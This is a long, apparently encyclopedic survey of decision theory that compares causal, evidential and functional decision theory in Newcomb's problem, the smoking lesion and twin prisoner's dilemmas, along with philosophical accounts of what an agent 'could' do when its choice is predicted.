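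Bourne and Caddick Bourne doubt that foreknowledge forces causal theorists to concede. They quote a letter in which Lewis considered whether to buy armor before a battle. The armor would greatly increase your chance of surviving but cost you everything you have. You learn from reliable news from the future that you will survive, but not whether you bought the armor. Lewis had "no idea" whether you should buy it and saw excellent reasons on both sides. He also denied that the appeal of saving the money was just a return to evidential thinking. So Lewis doesn't seem to have thought that news from the future simply overrides the chances in deciding how to act.

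In the example with the coin and the boxes, the two-boxer can still object that the one-boxer left a thousand behind. Price answers that, on his reading of the counterfactuals, the one-boxer would have received only the thousand if he had taken both boxes. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the two-boxer's complaint doesn't depend on the one-boxer accepting her counterfactuals. He has turned down free money by her standards, while she has thrown away a very good chance of a million by his. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think each can make the other look absurd without showing that the other is irrational.

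## How functional decision theory varies the algorithm's output

When Joe supposes that he chooses differently, causal decision theory (CDT) keeps only the correlations that his act would produce, while evidential decision theory (EDT) keeps them all. Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the correlation between his choice and the Predictor's forecast but drops the one between smoking and a gene. Like CDT, FDT intervenes on a causal graph, but it intervenes on the output of Joe's decision algorithm instead of on his act.

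### Three places to put the choice

We can use Pearl's method to work out what follows from setting a variable, but the method doesn't specify which variable represents an agent's choice. In *Decision theory* (2009), Anna Salamon describes three kinds of could/would/should algorithm that differ in which variable they use. Each treats the possible values of its variable as what it "could" do, and intervenes on that variable to find what "would" follow.

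An *act agent* sets its own act and leaves the forecast alone. It is a causal decision theorist, so it takes both boxes.

An *innards agent* sets its own innards, Salamon's term for the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. This changes the forecast too, as a change to Joe's brain state before the scan would, so the agent takes one box.

An *algorithm-output agent* sets the output of an abstract computation that its brain carries out. If the computation returns "one-box", the agent takes one box, and anyone who has correctly worked out its output will have expected that, so this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem too.

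The last two agents act differently in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Joe plays against someone Salamon calls Clippy, and each can cooperate (keep quiet) or defect (inform on the other). Clippy can't scan Joe's brain but happens to run the same algorithm. Different circuitry in Joe's head would have no effect on Clippy, so if Joe is an innards agent, he defects. If he is an algorithm-output agent and thinks it likely enough that Clippy shares his algorithm, he cooperates, because the output that makes him cooperate also makes Clippy cooperate.

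All three variables fit on one graph, with an arrow from the algorithm's output to the innards and another from the innards to the act. The act agent intervenes on its act, which cuts the link from its innards and makes the forecast look irrelevant. The innards agent cuts the link from the algorithm's output to its innards, which makes Clippy's choice look irrelevant. Salamon told a reader that each agent has to treat the variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything that isn't downstream of it. For an algorithm-output agent, that might include the outputs of algorithms that are only similar to its own.

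### From timeless to functional decision theory

Salamon took the idea of setting an algorithm's output from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described his *timeless decision theory* in a 2010 manuscript. Wei Dai had proposed a related theory, *updateless decision theory*, in 2009. An agent following Dai's theory chooses how to respond to each possible observation without first updating its beliefs on the one it makes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. FDT's developers worked out much of it in unpublished conversations.

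Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Their *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is the longest statement of the theory. The *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020. MIRI had announced an early version of that paper in *New paper* (2017), claiming that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every problem the paper covers.

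Schwarz reviewed that statement in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says it is driven by the intuition that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that, by this standard, the best agent would take one box and would smoke in the smoking lesion case, while CDT and EDT each recommend only one of these choices.

One argument that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case concerns binding commitments. Before the Predictor makes its forecast, a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box, because this makes her much more likely to get the million. She would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't improve her chance of avoiding cancer. So the cases differ even by her own standards. However, she can reply that the commitment is useful only because she makes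 it before the forecast, when it can still influence the Predictor. The argument therefore doesn't show that she should take one box after the forecast.

### Intervening on a function

FDT treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent asks which output of this very function would have the best results. In the notation used for CDT, the expected utility of an output a is

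U(a) = Σ P(O | do(f(x) = a)) · u(O)

Here f is the agent's decision function and x is everything it takes as input. FDT sets the output of f on x, whereas the interventionist formula for CDT sets the act. CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same answer if nothing correlates with the act except its effects, as when someone buys a raffle ticket.

The formula has Joe work out f(x) by making suppositions about f(x). This isn't circular, because he only needs a way to refer to the output, and he can have that before he knows what the output is. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by Stephen Kleene that shows how to construct a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

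Joe also needs to know what else changes with the output. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both adding 6288 and 1048. If the first displays 7336, we can be fairly sure that the second does too, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' displays *subjunctively depend* on the function that both compute. More generally, two events are subjunctively dependent if the output of the same function determines both, whether or not one causes the other.

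We would expect the calculators' answers to match even if aliens had built one of them without ever hearing of us, so the match doesn't require a common cause, such as a design by the same engineers. Some correlations don't involve subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

On this view, the Predictor is like a second calculator. It has a model of Joe that is good enough to work out what his function returns, though it needn't run an exact copy of that function. If the model is imperfect, the prediction depends less strongly on the function's output.

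### The Predictor and the lesion

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time. If Joe's function returns "one-box", he takes only the opaque box, and there is a 99% chance that it is full. If it returns "two-box", he takes both boxes, and there is a 1% chance that the opaque one is full. FDT and EDT use the same probabilities, so both give expected payoffs of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. Neither theory requires Joe to believe that he sends a signal into the past.

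Once Joe is almost certain that he will take one box, he should be about 99% sure that it is full. Under FDT, this gives him no reason to take the $1,000 as well, because he assesses two-boxing by supposing that his function returns "two-box", and on that supposition the box is probably empty. That confidence depended on the function returning "one-box". A causal decision theorist uses the same updated probability for both acts, and so would take both boxes.

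Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculators to criticize the dominance argument. They say that holding the forecast fixed while changing Joe's act is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336. But a two-boxer might welcome this comparison. If the calculator in Paris had displayed 3159, we would naturally say that it would have malfunctioned and that the one in Tokyo would still have been right. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, a different choice by Joe is rather like such a malfunction. A functional decision theorist has to say that Joe is still working out what to decide, not asking what would happen if his brain failed to carry out his decision, so he should consider different answers to the sum.

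The method also gives stable advice to the man who met Death. Suppose that what is written in Death's book depends on the man's decision function and that Death is right 90% of the time. Then he has a 10% chance of living whichever city his function returns. A small cost of travel is enough reason to stay, and it is worth paying up to 0.4 units of utility for the coin that Death can't predict, which gives him a 50% chance. These figures don't change as he becomes surer of what he will do. (EDT gives the same advice here.)

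FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion makes people enjoy smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to those who enjoy it, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion or whether she would enjoy smoking.

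The lesion determines which of two decision functions she runs, one that values smoking and one that doesn't, but neither function's output affects whether she gets cancer. Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is one half, and the function that doesn't value smoking returns "refrain". Her expected utility is then 500,500 if the function that values smoking returns "smoke", and 500,000 if that function returns "refrain". The difference is the value of smoking multiplied by the chance that she runs the function that values it. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

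This calculation requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, which was also the difficulty with using the case against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the case is contrived. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

They offer a simpler case in its place. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is convinced that she always takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had struck and that she was about to lose $900 overall. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Under CDT and FDT she takes the $100, because intervening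 on the act or on the function's output leaves the chance of a ray unchanged. It would be odd to start with such a belief, but an agent who did and followed EDT could not escape it.

### Playing against an exact twin

Now suppose that Joe plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. They are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Joe gets:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
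|---|---|---|
| Joe cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Joe defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. If Joe follows CDT, he defects, because defecting gets him $1,000 more whatever his twin does. His twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. If they follow FDT, each reasons that they will both reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so both cooperate.

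FDT can recommend cooperating even if Joe is unsure whether the other player runs his function. Let s be his credence that the other player does, and suppose that otherwise the two choices are independent. Cooperating then gets him 1,000,000s − 1,000 more on average than defecting, so FDT recommends it if s is more than one in a thousand. If the payoffs were less lopsided, he would need to be more confident.

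Some one-boxers say that, in the twin case, Joe controls what his twin does. If both are deterministic programs in identical simulated rooms, light years apart, and receive exactly the same inputs, Joe only has to paint a red circle on his own wall for one to appear on his twin's. He doesn't change the twin's plans, since the twin was always going to paint whatever Joe paints. But in deciding what to paint, Joe seems to decide what will be on both walls.

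The twin controls Joe in the same sense, which makes "control" a slightly misleading word. It seems better to say that one computation settles what both of them do. How much it settles depends on how much they have in common. Exact copies will paint the same picture. Two strangers who play the same simple game might share only a short calculation about its payoffs, which could be enough to make them play alike but not paint alike. Similarly, the Predictor may be able to foresee that Joe will take one box without knowing what he would paint. The forecast then depends only on the small part of Joe that decides about boxes.

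A causal decision theorist can accept this whole description and still say that the shared computation gives Joe no influence over the other room, and that he was unlucky to face an opponent who defects. But the two-boxers' common complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality doesn't apply here, because nobody hands out money based on a forecast, and the twins do badly just because they both follow CDT.

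### Which function, and who else runs it?

Functional decision theory assumes that we can tell when two systems compute the same function. The philosopher Will MacAskill challenges that assumption in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which he posted on the forum LessWrong. People there were still arguing about the theory in the summer of 2026, in posts such as "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong".

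MacAskill points out that a Predictor can do better than chance without anything like a model of Joe's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the Predictor might look only at nationality. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people work this way, so FDT would rarely recommend one-boxing, even though that recommendation was supposed to motivate the theory.

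Several people replied that two-boxing is the right answer here. If Joe knows he is Scottish, his choice gives him no further evidence about what the Predictor did, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The tickle defense relies on this same screening off, which seems to deal with the example. The objection is stronger if the Predictor relies on something Joe can't observe, such as an electrical rhythm in his brain that happens to accompany one-boxing. His choice is then evidence about the forecast, and it is unclear whether the rhythm counts as a representation of his decision function. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, admits that FDT may recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like. He treats this as a problem that a better account of the dependence must address.

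MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line between cases that differ only by degree. A simple physical process could influence both whether people take one box and whether the money is there, and it could gradually be made more complicated until it amounts to a Predictor reasoning about Joe. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

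Demski and another commenter, Vaniver, reply that good decisions often switch suddenly. If one hotel's price gradually rises, at some point you should book the other. But at that point the two hotels are equally good, so switching makes little difference. If computing Joe's function is all or nothing, one-boxing would go abruptly from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to as much as $979,000 better. The hotel comparison works only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it does when they say errors weaken it, but they don't explain how to measure it.

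MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which function a system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and none whenever ours does. It might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the same sums as ours for people who use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks nothing about the calculator itself settles which. By the same reasoning, whether a Predictor that simulates Joe runs Joe's function depends on how we choose to interpret the Predictor's states. What FDT tells Joe to do then depends on that choice too.

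One reply is that it doesn't matter whether we call the two functions the same. The foreign calculator's display matches ours with the sign reversed, so we can work out either display from the other. If Joe's brain returns "two-box" and a French simulation of him returns "deux boîtes", Joe can consider the two outputs as a pair. Commenters on *Decision theory* had discussed a similar idea ten years earlier. Vladimir Nesov suggested relating the processes in two heads directly, without calling both instances of an abstract object. He compared this to seeing that two plants are alike without believing in an ideal plant.

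This seems to answer the calculator example, but MacAskill also worries that if any mapping between physical states and steps of a computation is allowed, a great many systems will match Joe's function. If some part of the American economy happened to match it, then to suppose that his function returned something else, Joe would have to suppose that the economy was different too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to his choice. Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this result.

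Perhaps the mapping should have to work for many inputs, not just for what actually happens. The foreign calculator would pass that test, and a chance match in the economy presumably wouldn't. That would still leave borderline cases, such as a rough sketch of Joe's reasoning in the Predictor's notes.

Demski also thinks that anyone who denies that there are facts about computation will have trouble outside decision theory, because in his view whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes. This won't persuade someone who thinks that suffering depends on biology.

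### The rival theories on one graph

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare the theories without first settling which physical systems compute what. They are mainly interested in software, because other agents can copy or inspect a program's code. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for Joe's act is his decision rule. The Predictor's forecast depends on that rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism for the forecast.

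CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the link between the act and the decision rule and leaves the forecast unchanged. EDT conditions on the act, which gives Joe evidence about his rule and therefore about the forecast. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast.

To deal with the twins, we also have to define an intervention on a rule. Suppose that Joe and his twin are programs with the same source code, which each machine translates into a working decision rule. One kind of intervention changes the result of this translation only on Joe's machine, so the twin's rule stays the same, as it would in an ordinary physical graph. The other kind changes how the code translates everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with this second kind of intervention *logical-causal*.

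These choices define six theories. The "updateless" ones evaluate a whole decision rule without first accounting for what the agent has observed. This matters when, for example, the agent can see into both boxes.

| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act in a physical graph | Two boxes | Defect |
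| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the act in a logical-causal graph | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule in a logical-causal graph | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT gives the same answers as Salamon's innards agent. So we can get one-boxing from interventions without mentioning abstract computations, as long as we let Joe choose his rule and not just his act. An ordinary causal decision theorist will object that when Joe stands in front of the boxes, he can no longer choose the rule he had when the Predictor studied him. Only the twin case requires the logical-causal graph.

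The theories also differ in what an agent would have to know to apply them. An agent could learn what EDT requires by watching similar agents and recording what they do and what they get. It could learn what CDT requires from a randomized trial that assigned acts to agents, provided that the Predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the trial would randomly assign decision rules instead. FDT would call for a trial in which a function returns a different answer everywhere at once, and nobody knows how to run one. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what FDT requires it to know. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

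Demski suspects that the difficulty isn't unique to FDT. If a robot plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself, it might more easily conclude that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other. That may be right, but the robot observes a perfect correlation. FDT also requires it to tell which correlations come from a shared function.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it requires only the correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. But for anyone who rejected EDT because of the smoking lesion and doesn't accept the tickle defense, that difference is the reason to prefer FDT.

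## What an agent could do when its choice is predicted

All the theories compare one-boxing with two-boxing, so they assume that Joe could do either. But suppose that Joe is a deterministic system, that the Predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, and that he is about to take them. In one clear sense, he couldn't take only one box, but that may not be the sense of "could" that matters when he is deciding what to do.

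### Four readings of "could"

"Could" sometimes means *physically possible given the exact past*. On this reading, we hold fixed the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some earlier time, then ask whether Joe takes one box in any possible world that matches. If determinism is true, only the actual world matches, so he couldn't take one box. This result doesn't depend on the Predictor, since a deterministic shopper who buys apples couldn't have bought pears in the same sense, even if nobody had tried to predict her choice.

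Daniel Dennett calls this way of judging possibilities the narrow method. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, discusses Dennett's example of a steamship travelling at 20 knots. We would normally say that the ship can do 25, but by the narrow method it can do only exactly 20. Dennett concludes that we should usually consider worlds that differ slightly from the actual one.

According to the *conditional analysis*, Joe could take one box as long as he would do so if he chose to. Joe meets this condition, since nothing physically prevents him from taking just one box. *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (Knowles 2025) repeats the standard counterexample, in which a hypnotist manipulates someone into not wanting to go for a walk. She would go if she wanted to, but she isn't free to go, because she isn't free to want to. Similarly, a Predictor might protect its record by hypnotizing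 Joe so that he can't bear to leave $1,000 behind. Joe would still take one box if he chose to, so the analysis would still imply that he could, even though he isn't free to make that choice.

"Could" can also mean *not ruled out by what the agent knows*. *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* describes puzzles about an agent who has good reason to think that someone has correctly predicted what he will do, but who doesn't know which of several seemingly open acts he will perform. Joe is in this position until he makes up his mind. This sense of "could" also covers events that nobody chooses. You could have a heart attack at any moment, even though you can't have one at will.

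*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the source of that last contrast, offers a fourth reading based on simple planning programs. Such a program starts with a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of actions. It labels a situation *reachable* if it finds a series of actions that leads to it. For example, Berkeley is reachable from San Jose for a driver who knows the way to San Francisco and the way on from there, whether or not she makes the trip. The program has to label its own actions as reachable at the outset because it builds its plans from them.

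Yudkowsky thinks the feeling that we could do something is what having such a label in our heads feels like. This explains how it can be true that someone could jump off a cliff, even though he would never choose to and it is impossible that he will hit the ground. His search treats jumping as an available action, but his makeup ensures that the search will never select it.

The readings give different results when we change Joe's state of mind:

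| Could Joe take one box? | He is still deliberating | He is under hypnosis and doesn't know it | He is certain that he will take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible given the exact past | No | No | No |
| Would do it if he chose to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not ruled out by what he knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reachable in his own search | Yes | Yes, if he still considers it | Yes |

Reachability explains why both acts seem open to Joe, but the label can be wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know that his arm is paralyzed will treat raising it as reachable. We therefore need more than the label to know what an agent can do.

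### Why consider acts that one will not take?

Yudkowsky's account helps with a puzzle about could/would/should algorithms, which list acts, estimate what each would yield and take the best. Salamon divided the puzzle into four pieces:

1. Such algorithms are common. People, some animals, and many game-playing and scheduling programs work roughly this way, which suggests that it is useful to do so.
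2. The obvious explanation of their usefulness fails. We tend to imagine that several futures are really open and that careful thought lets the agent pick the best one. But a deterministic agent goes through a single sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and some "taking an action". Why should it do better than a deterministic system of another kind?
3. The "woulds" that useful algorithms compute are presumably not arbitrary numbers, but it is unclear which properties they need or how to compute them.
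4. If an agent will in fact take one act, then asking what would happen if it took another is asking about something impossible. It needs a way to suppose that it takes the other act without concluding that the laws of physics would have been broken.

Even when an agent's choice is predictable, examining the alternatives helps produce it. Suppose a program has to choose whichever of −1, 0 and 10 makes some function largest. It calculates the function's value for each number and returns 10, which gives the highest value. It was always going to return 10, but only because it calculated and compared all three values. A different program that skipped those steps might return something worse.

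Yudkowsky goes further and says you can't write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can possibly output. That seems a little too strong. A chess program could follow a fixed rule that gives a move for every position, without searching. But for the rule to be any good, some earlier process must have found out which moves work, perhaps through long trial and error. Searching lets a program handle positions that nobody has prepared it for.

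This explains why it is useful to consider several acts, but not how to evaluate them. Joe can't try one-boxing to see what he would get before he decides, so he has to rely on a model, and he can't learn by searching whether that model should hold the forecast fixed. Salamon's last two pieces therefore remain unsolved.

One of her critics complained that her definition excludes nothing, because even a pebble could be described as an agent that assigns zero utility to everything except obeying the laws of physics, and so obeys them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about Mars. Someone who learns celestial mechanics could still insist that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", but this would mean only that Mars could be elsewhere if it were different.

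Another of Salamon's readers replied that we should look inside the system. A chess computer has internal states that represent possible moves and their scores, and it would play a different move if the scores were suitably different. We have no evidence that a pebble has such states. This answers the objection for clear cases, though it is hard to say what counts as evidence that a brain has considered an alternative. The critic also doubted that people often work this way, since we sometimes choose by instinct and invent the comparison afterwards. If the critic is right, could/would/should algorithms are less common than Salamon suggests, but they still differ from pebbles.

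Yudkowsky told his commenters that choosing doesn't require a physically possible alternative, just as a calculator really adds even though it couldn't have given a different answer. One objected that this is a matter of definition. Perhaps it is, but then so is the claim that a choice is real only if the exact past leaves more than one option open.

### Leaving out the agent's preferences

Knowles argues that we have no good reason to treat physical possibility given the exact past, which he calls *all-in* possibility, as more real than other kinds. Holding more facts fixed doesn't make it more real. If it did, we should hold every fact fixed, including future ones, and then only what actually happens would be possible, even if determinism were false. Joe's inability to change the past or the laws doesn't show that all-in possibility is more real either, because in the worlds where he does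 otherwise, the past or the laws are different and he doesn't have to change them.

Knowles prefers what he calls *gap-agential* possibility, where we hold fixed the external facts of an agent's situation but leave his desires, values and intentions blank. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy from a van, for example, we first list the flavors on sale, then use his tastes to work out which one he will choose. If we had used his tastes to draw up the list, we would have nothing left to compare the flavors with. The philosopher Christian List makes a related point about decision theory, although Knowles thinks List holds too many facts fixed. If agents never had more than one option, it would be trivially true that they always choose the option with the highest expected utility, and also the one with the lowest.

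Knowles finds the same pattern in excuses. "Anyone would have done the same" is a good excuse if it means anyone in those external circumstances, but a poor one if it means anyone exactly like me. His account also handles hypnosis better than the conditional analysis. It holds the hypnotist's influence fixed because that influence is external, so the hypnotized Joe can't take one box. To apply the account generally, we have to know which desires are the agent's own. Knowles admits he has no full theory of that but thinks everyone needs one.

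Steward doubts that "could" depends on a choice of possible worlds. If you regret a wrong turn and say you could have gone left, you are remembering that the road was clear and nobody was forcing you to go right. In another of her examples, from J. L. Austin, a golfer misses a short putt and says he could have holed it. Nearby worlds where he succeeds show at most that he *would* or *might* have holed it if things had been different. Steward thinks "could" attributes to him an ability he had in the actual world.

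Steward and Knowles disagree about what "could" means, but both accounts seem to let an unhypnotized Joe take one box, since he is able to pick up a single box and nothing outside him prevents it. This doesn't settle what he would get. The forecast and the contents of the box are external facts by the time he chooses, so on Knowles's account we might hold them fixed when working out what he *can* do. It would take a further argument to show that he should also hold them fixed when working out what *would* happen if he took one box.

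### What decision theory needs from an option

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks which sense of "can" decision theory needs. Your beliefs and desires affect which way you go at a junction on a hike, but not whether you hit the ground after falling out of a helicopter. Schwarz suggests that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. He requires a decision because a variation in beliefs could also include believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and people can't choose to believe that at will.

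By this test, Joe can take one box. If he had found Dummett's advice convincing, he would have decided to take one box and done so. Neither determinism nor the forecast stops his actions from depending on his beliefs and desires. The test is less clear about the hypnotized Joe, because Schwarz leaves open how much variation the test allows. He asks, for example, whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for someone with severe arachnophobia.

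How we describe an act also matters. Suppose you find some blueberries that, for all you know, might be poisonous. If we treated "eat a blueberry" as an option, its expected utility would ignore the risk of poisoning, because blueberries aren't poisonous. The option has to be something like "eat a berry from this bush". For the same reason, "take the opaque box with a million dollars in it" isn't an option for Joe. Neither is "take one box and prove the Predictor wrong", because he can't become certain that he will do that just by deciding to.

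Schwarz considers making this a general rule: an act is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by deciding. Taken strictly, the rule excludes taking one box too, because Joe's muscles might fail. Treating *deciding* to take one box as his real option may not help, because he might also be unsure what he has decided. We also often control our movements more finely than we can describe. An experienced marksman, for example, chooses among thousands of slightly different ways to hold his rifle without having a separate thought about each.

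Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's designers can give each motor command its own label in the robot's probability function. The robot might learn from experience that a certain command moves it left 80% of the time, and less often on a slippery floor. When it chooses the command, it becomes certain of the label but not of anything about the outside world. Schwarz suggests modeling human decisions the same way. He thinks that in practice we can usually keep ordinary descriptions such as "take one box", because the details rarely affect the result.

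The question is harder when something interferes with the decision itself. Suppose a demon is watching your brain and will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. You can't decide to turn left, even if it seems best. Another demon makes you decide on whichever direction you were about to reject, so if you have good reason to turn left, you turn right. Schwarz is inclined to limit decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. Joe still has that control if the Predictor only studies his brain, but not if the Predictor keeps its perfect record by interfering with his decision.

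### Credences about one's own acts

A decision may make an agent certain of what she will do, but Isaac Levi held that she cannot have credences about which option she will choose while she is still deliberating. He argued, roughly, that an option must be a serious possibility for the agent. If she is sure that she will choose rationally and has worked out which option is best, she should have zero credence that she will take any other. The others are then no longer options, so the advice not to take them is empty.

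This argument assumes that an agent can do only what she hasn't ruled out. On Schwarz's account of "can", she can still perform an act she has rejected, even if she is certain that she won't, because she would have performed it if she had wanted something else. So she can predict her choice without losing her other options.

Reasoning from such a prediction still seems suspicious. If an agent simply did whatever it expected to do, any expectation would turn out correct, so the expectation can't be a good reason for the act. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares the logic of rational choice with the logic of truth, where self-reference also causes paradoxes. He proposes a principle of acyclicity to block paradoxical reasoning of this kind and argues that coherence requires it.

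Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, argues that agents sometimes need credences about their own acts. He uses a version of Egan's murder case in which 30% of people have a lesion that makes them miss. Of those who have it, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of the others. Hitting the target is worth 10, missing it −10 and refraining 0. At first the agent's credence that he will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the causal expected utility of shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so shooting looks better than refraining.

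But if shooting is better and the agent is rational, he should expect to shoot. Since 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, expecting to shoot gives him evidence that he would miss. Like Armendt, Joyce thinks CDT's initial ranking isn't yet a basis for action. One of Joyce's reasons is that the agent should be able to act on the ranking while remaining confident that he will do what is best. Here the agent ranks shooting first only because he thinks he probably won't shoot. We couldn't state this objection if the agent had no credences about his acts.

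The agent should revise his beliefs until his credence that he has the lesion is one half, at which point the two acts have equal utility. How likely he then thinks he is to shoot depends on how he regards his own inclinations. If he sees them as unconstrained by the lesion, he holds fixed the probability of having the lesion given each act, and his credence that he will shoot ends up at 60%. If he thinks the lesion partly causes what he does, he holds fixed the probability of shooting with and without the lesion, and his credence ends up at 40%. Joyce associates these approaches with libertarian and compatibilist ideas of free will. (Libertarians think free will requires determinism to be false, while compatibilists deny this.) Joyce leans towards the second approach but says he has no principled argument against the first.

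On Joyce's preferred approach, the agent's credence that he will shoot can't go above 70%, the figure for people with the lesion, however strongly he becomes inclined to shoot. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deciding to do something makes one certain of doing it. Joyce partly avoids the problem by saying that the final figures measure how strongly the agent leans towards each act and aren't straightforward predictions, which brings him a little closer to Levi.

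A causal decision theorist can ignore this dispute in Newcomb's problem because she ranks two-boxing higher whatever Joe expects to do. The dispute matters more for an evidential decision theorist. If she defines the probability that the box is full given one-boxing as a ratio of unconditional probabilities, she needs a credence above zero that Joe takes one box. She could avoid this requirement by treating conditional probabilities as basic.

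### A Predictor that is never wrong

If the Predictor is infallible, only two outcomes of the original four can occur:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Cannot occur |
| Agent two-boxes | Cannot occur | $1,000 |

The dominance argument relies on the fact that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. But nobody ever gets $1,001,000 or leaves with nothing, and a one-boxer can object that impossible outcomes shouldn't affect a decision. This idea gives Oesterheld's *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (2017) its title.

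The general principle that an agent should ignore outcomes that can't occur is too strong. A man who would never jump off a cliff won't hit the ground, but an important reason he doesn't jump is how bad hitting the ground would be. The one-boxer needs a narrower principle, on which the agent ignores only outcomes that can't occur *even on the supposition that he performs the act*. The fall then still counts, because the man will hit the ground if he jumps, but the $1,001,000 doesn't, because Joe won't get it if he takes both boxes. This result depends on supposing the act in the evidential or backtracking way. If Joe holds the contents of the boxes fixed and supposes only that he acts differently, he may well get $1,001,000. The narrower principle therefore helps the one-boxer only if he has already rejected the causal theorist's "would".

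The kind of infallibility the Predictor has also matters. If we are certain only that its forecast is right in the actual world, there are still possible worlds where Joe does otherwise and the forecast is wrong. The dominance argument is then as good as it was for a Predictor with 99% accuracy.

If there is no possible world where the Predictor is wrong, then it is impossible for the box to be full and Joe to take both. On the nearest-world account, "if the box were full and Joe took both, he would get $1,001,000" is then true by default, but so is "if the box were full and Joe took both, he would get nothing". A causal theorist who wants to rely on only the first needs a different account of such counterfactuals.

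Necessary infallibility also causes trouble for Knowles's sense of "could". If we hold the forecast fixed and the Predictor can't be wrong, only one act is possible for Joe, whatever he prefers. One could respond by letting the forecast vary with his preferences. Knowles already doesn't hold fixed all the facts about the distant past that, under determinism, would settle what an agent wants. But a causal theorist who lets the forecast vary to keep one-boxing possible has to explain why it shouldn't also vary when Joe works out what he would get.

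*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, considers the weaker kind of infallibility, where the prediction is certain to be right in the actual world. It argues that it is irrational to think such certainty makes a difference, and that people who think so are subject to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The main theories support the first claim. On EDT, one-boxing is better by $979,000 if the Predictor is 99% accurate, by $998,998 if it is 99.9999% accurate, and by $999,000 if it is certain to be right. On CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in all three cases. Going from 99.9999% accuracy to certainty therefore adds $2 to the difference on EDT and nothing on CDT, so it doesn't change which choice is better on either theory.

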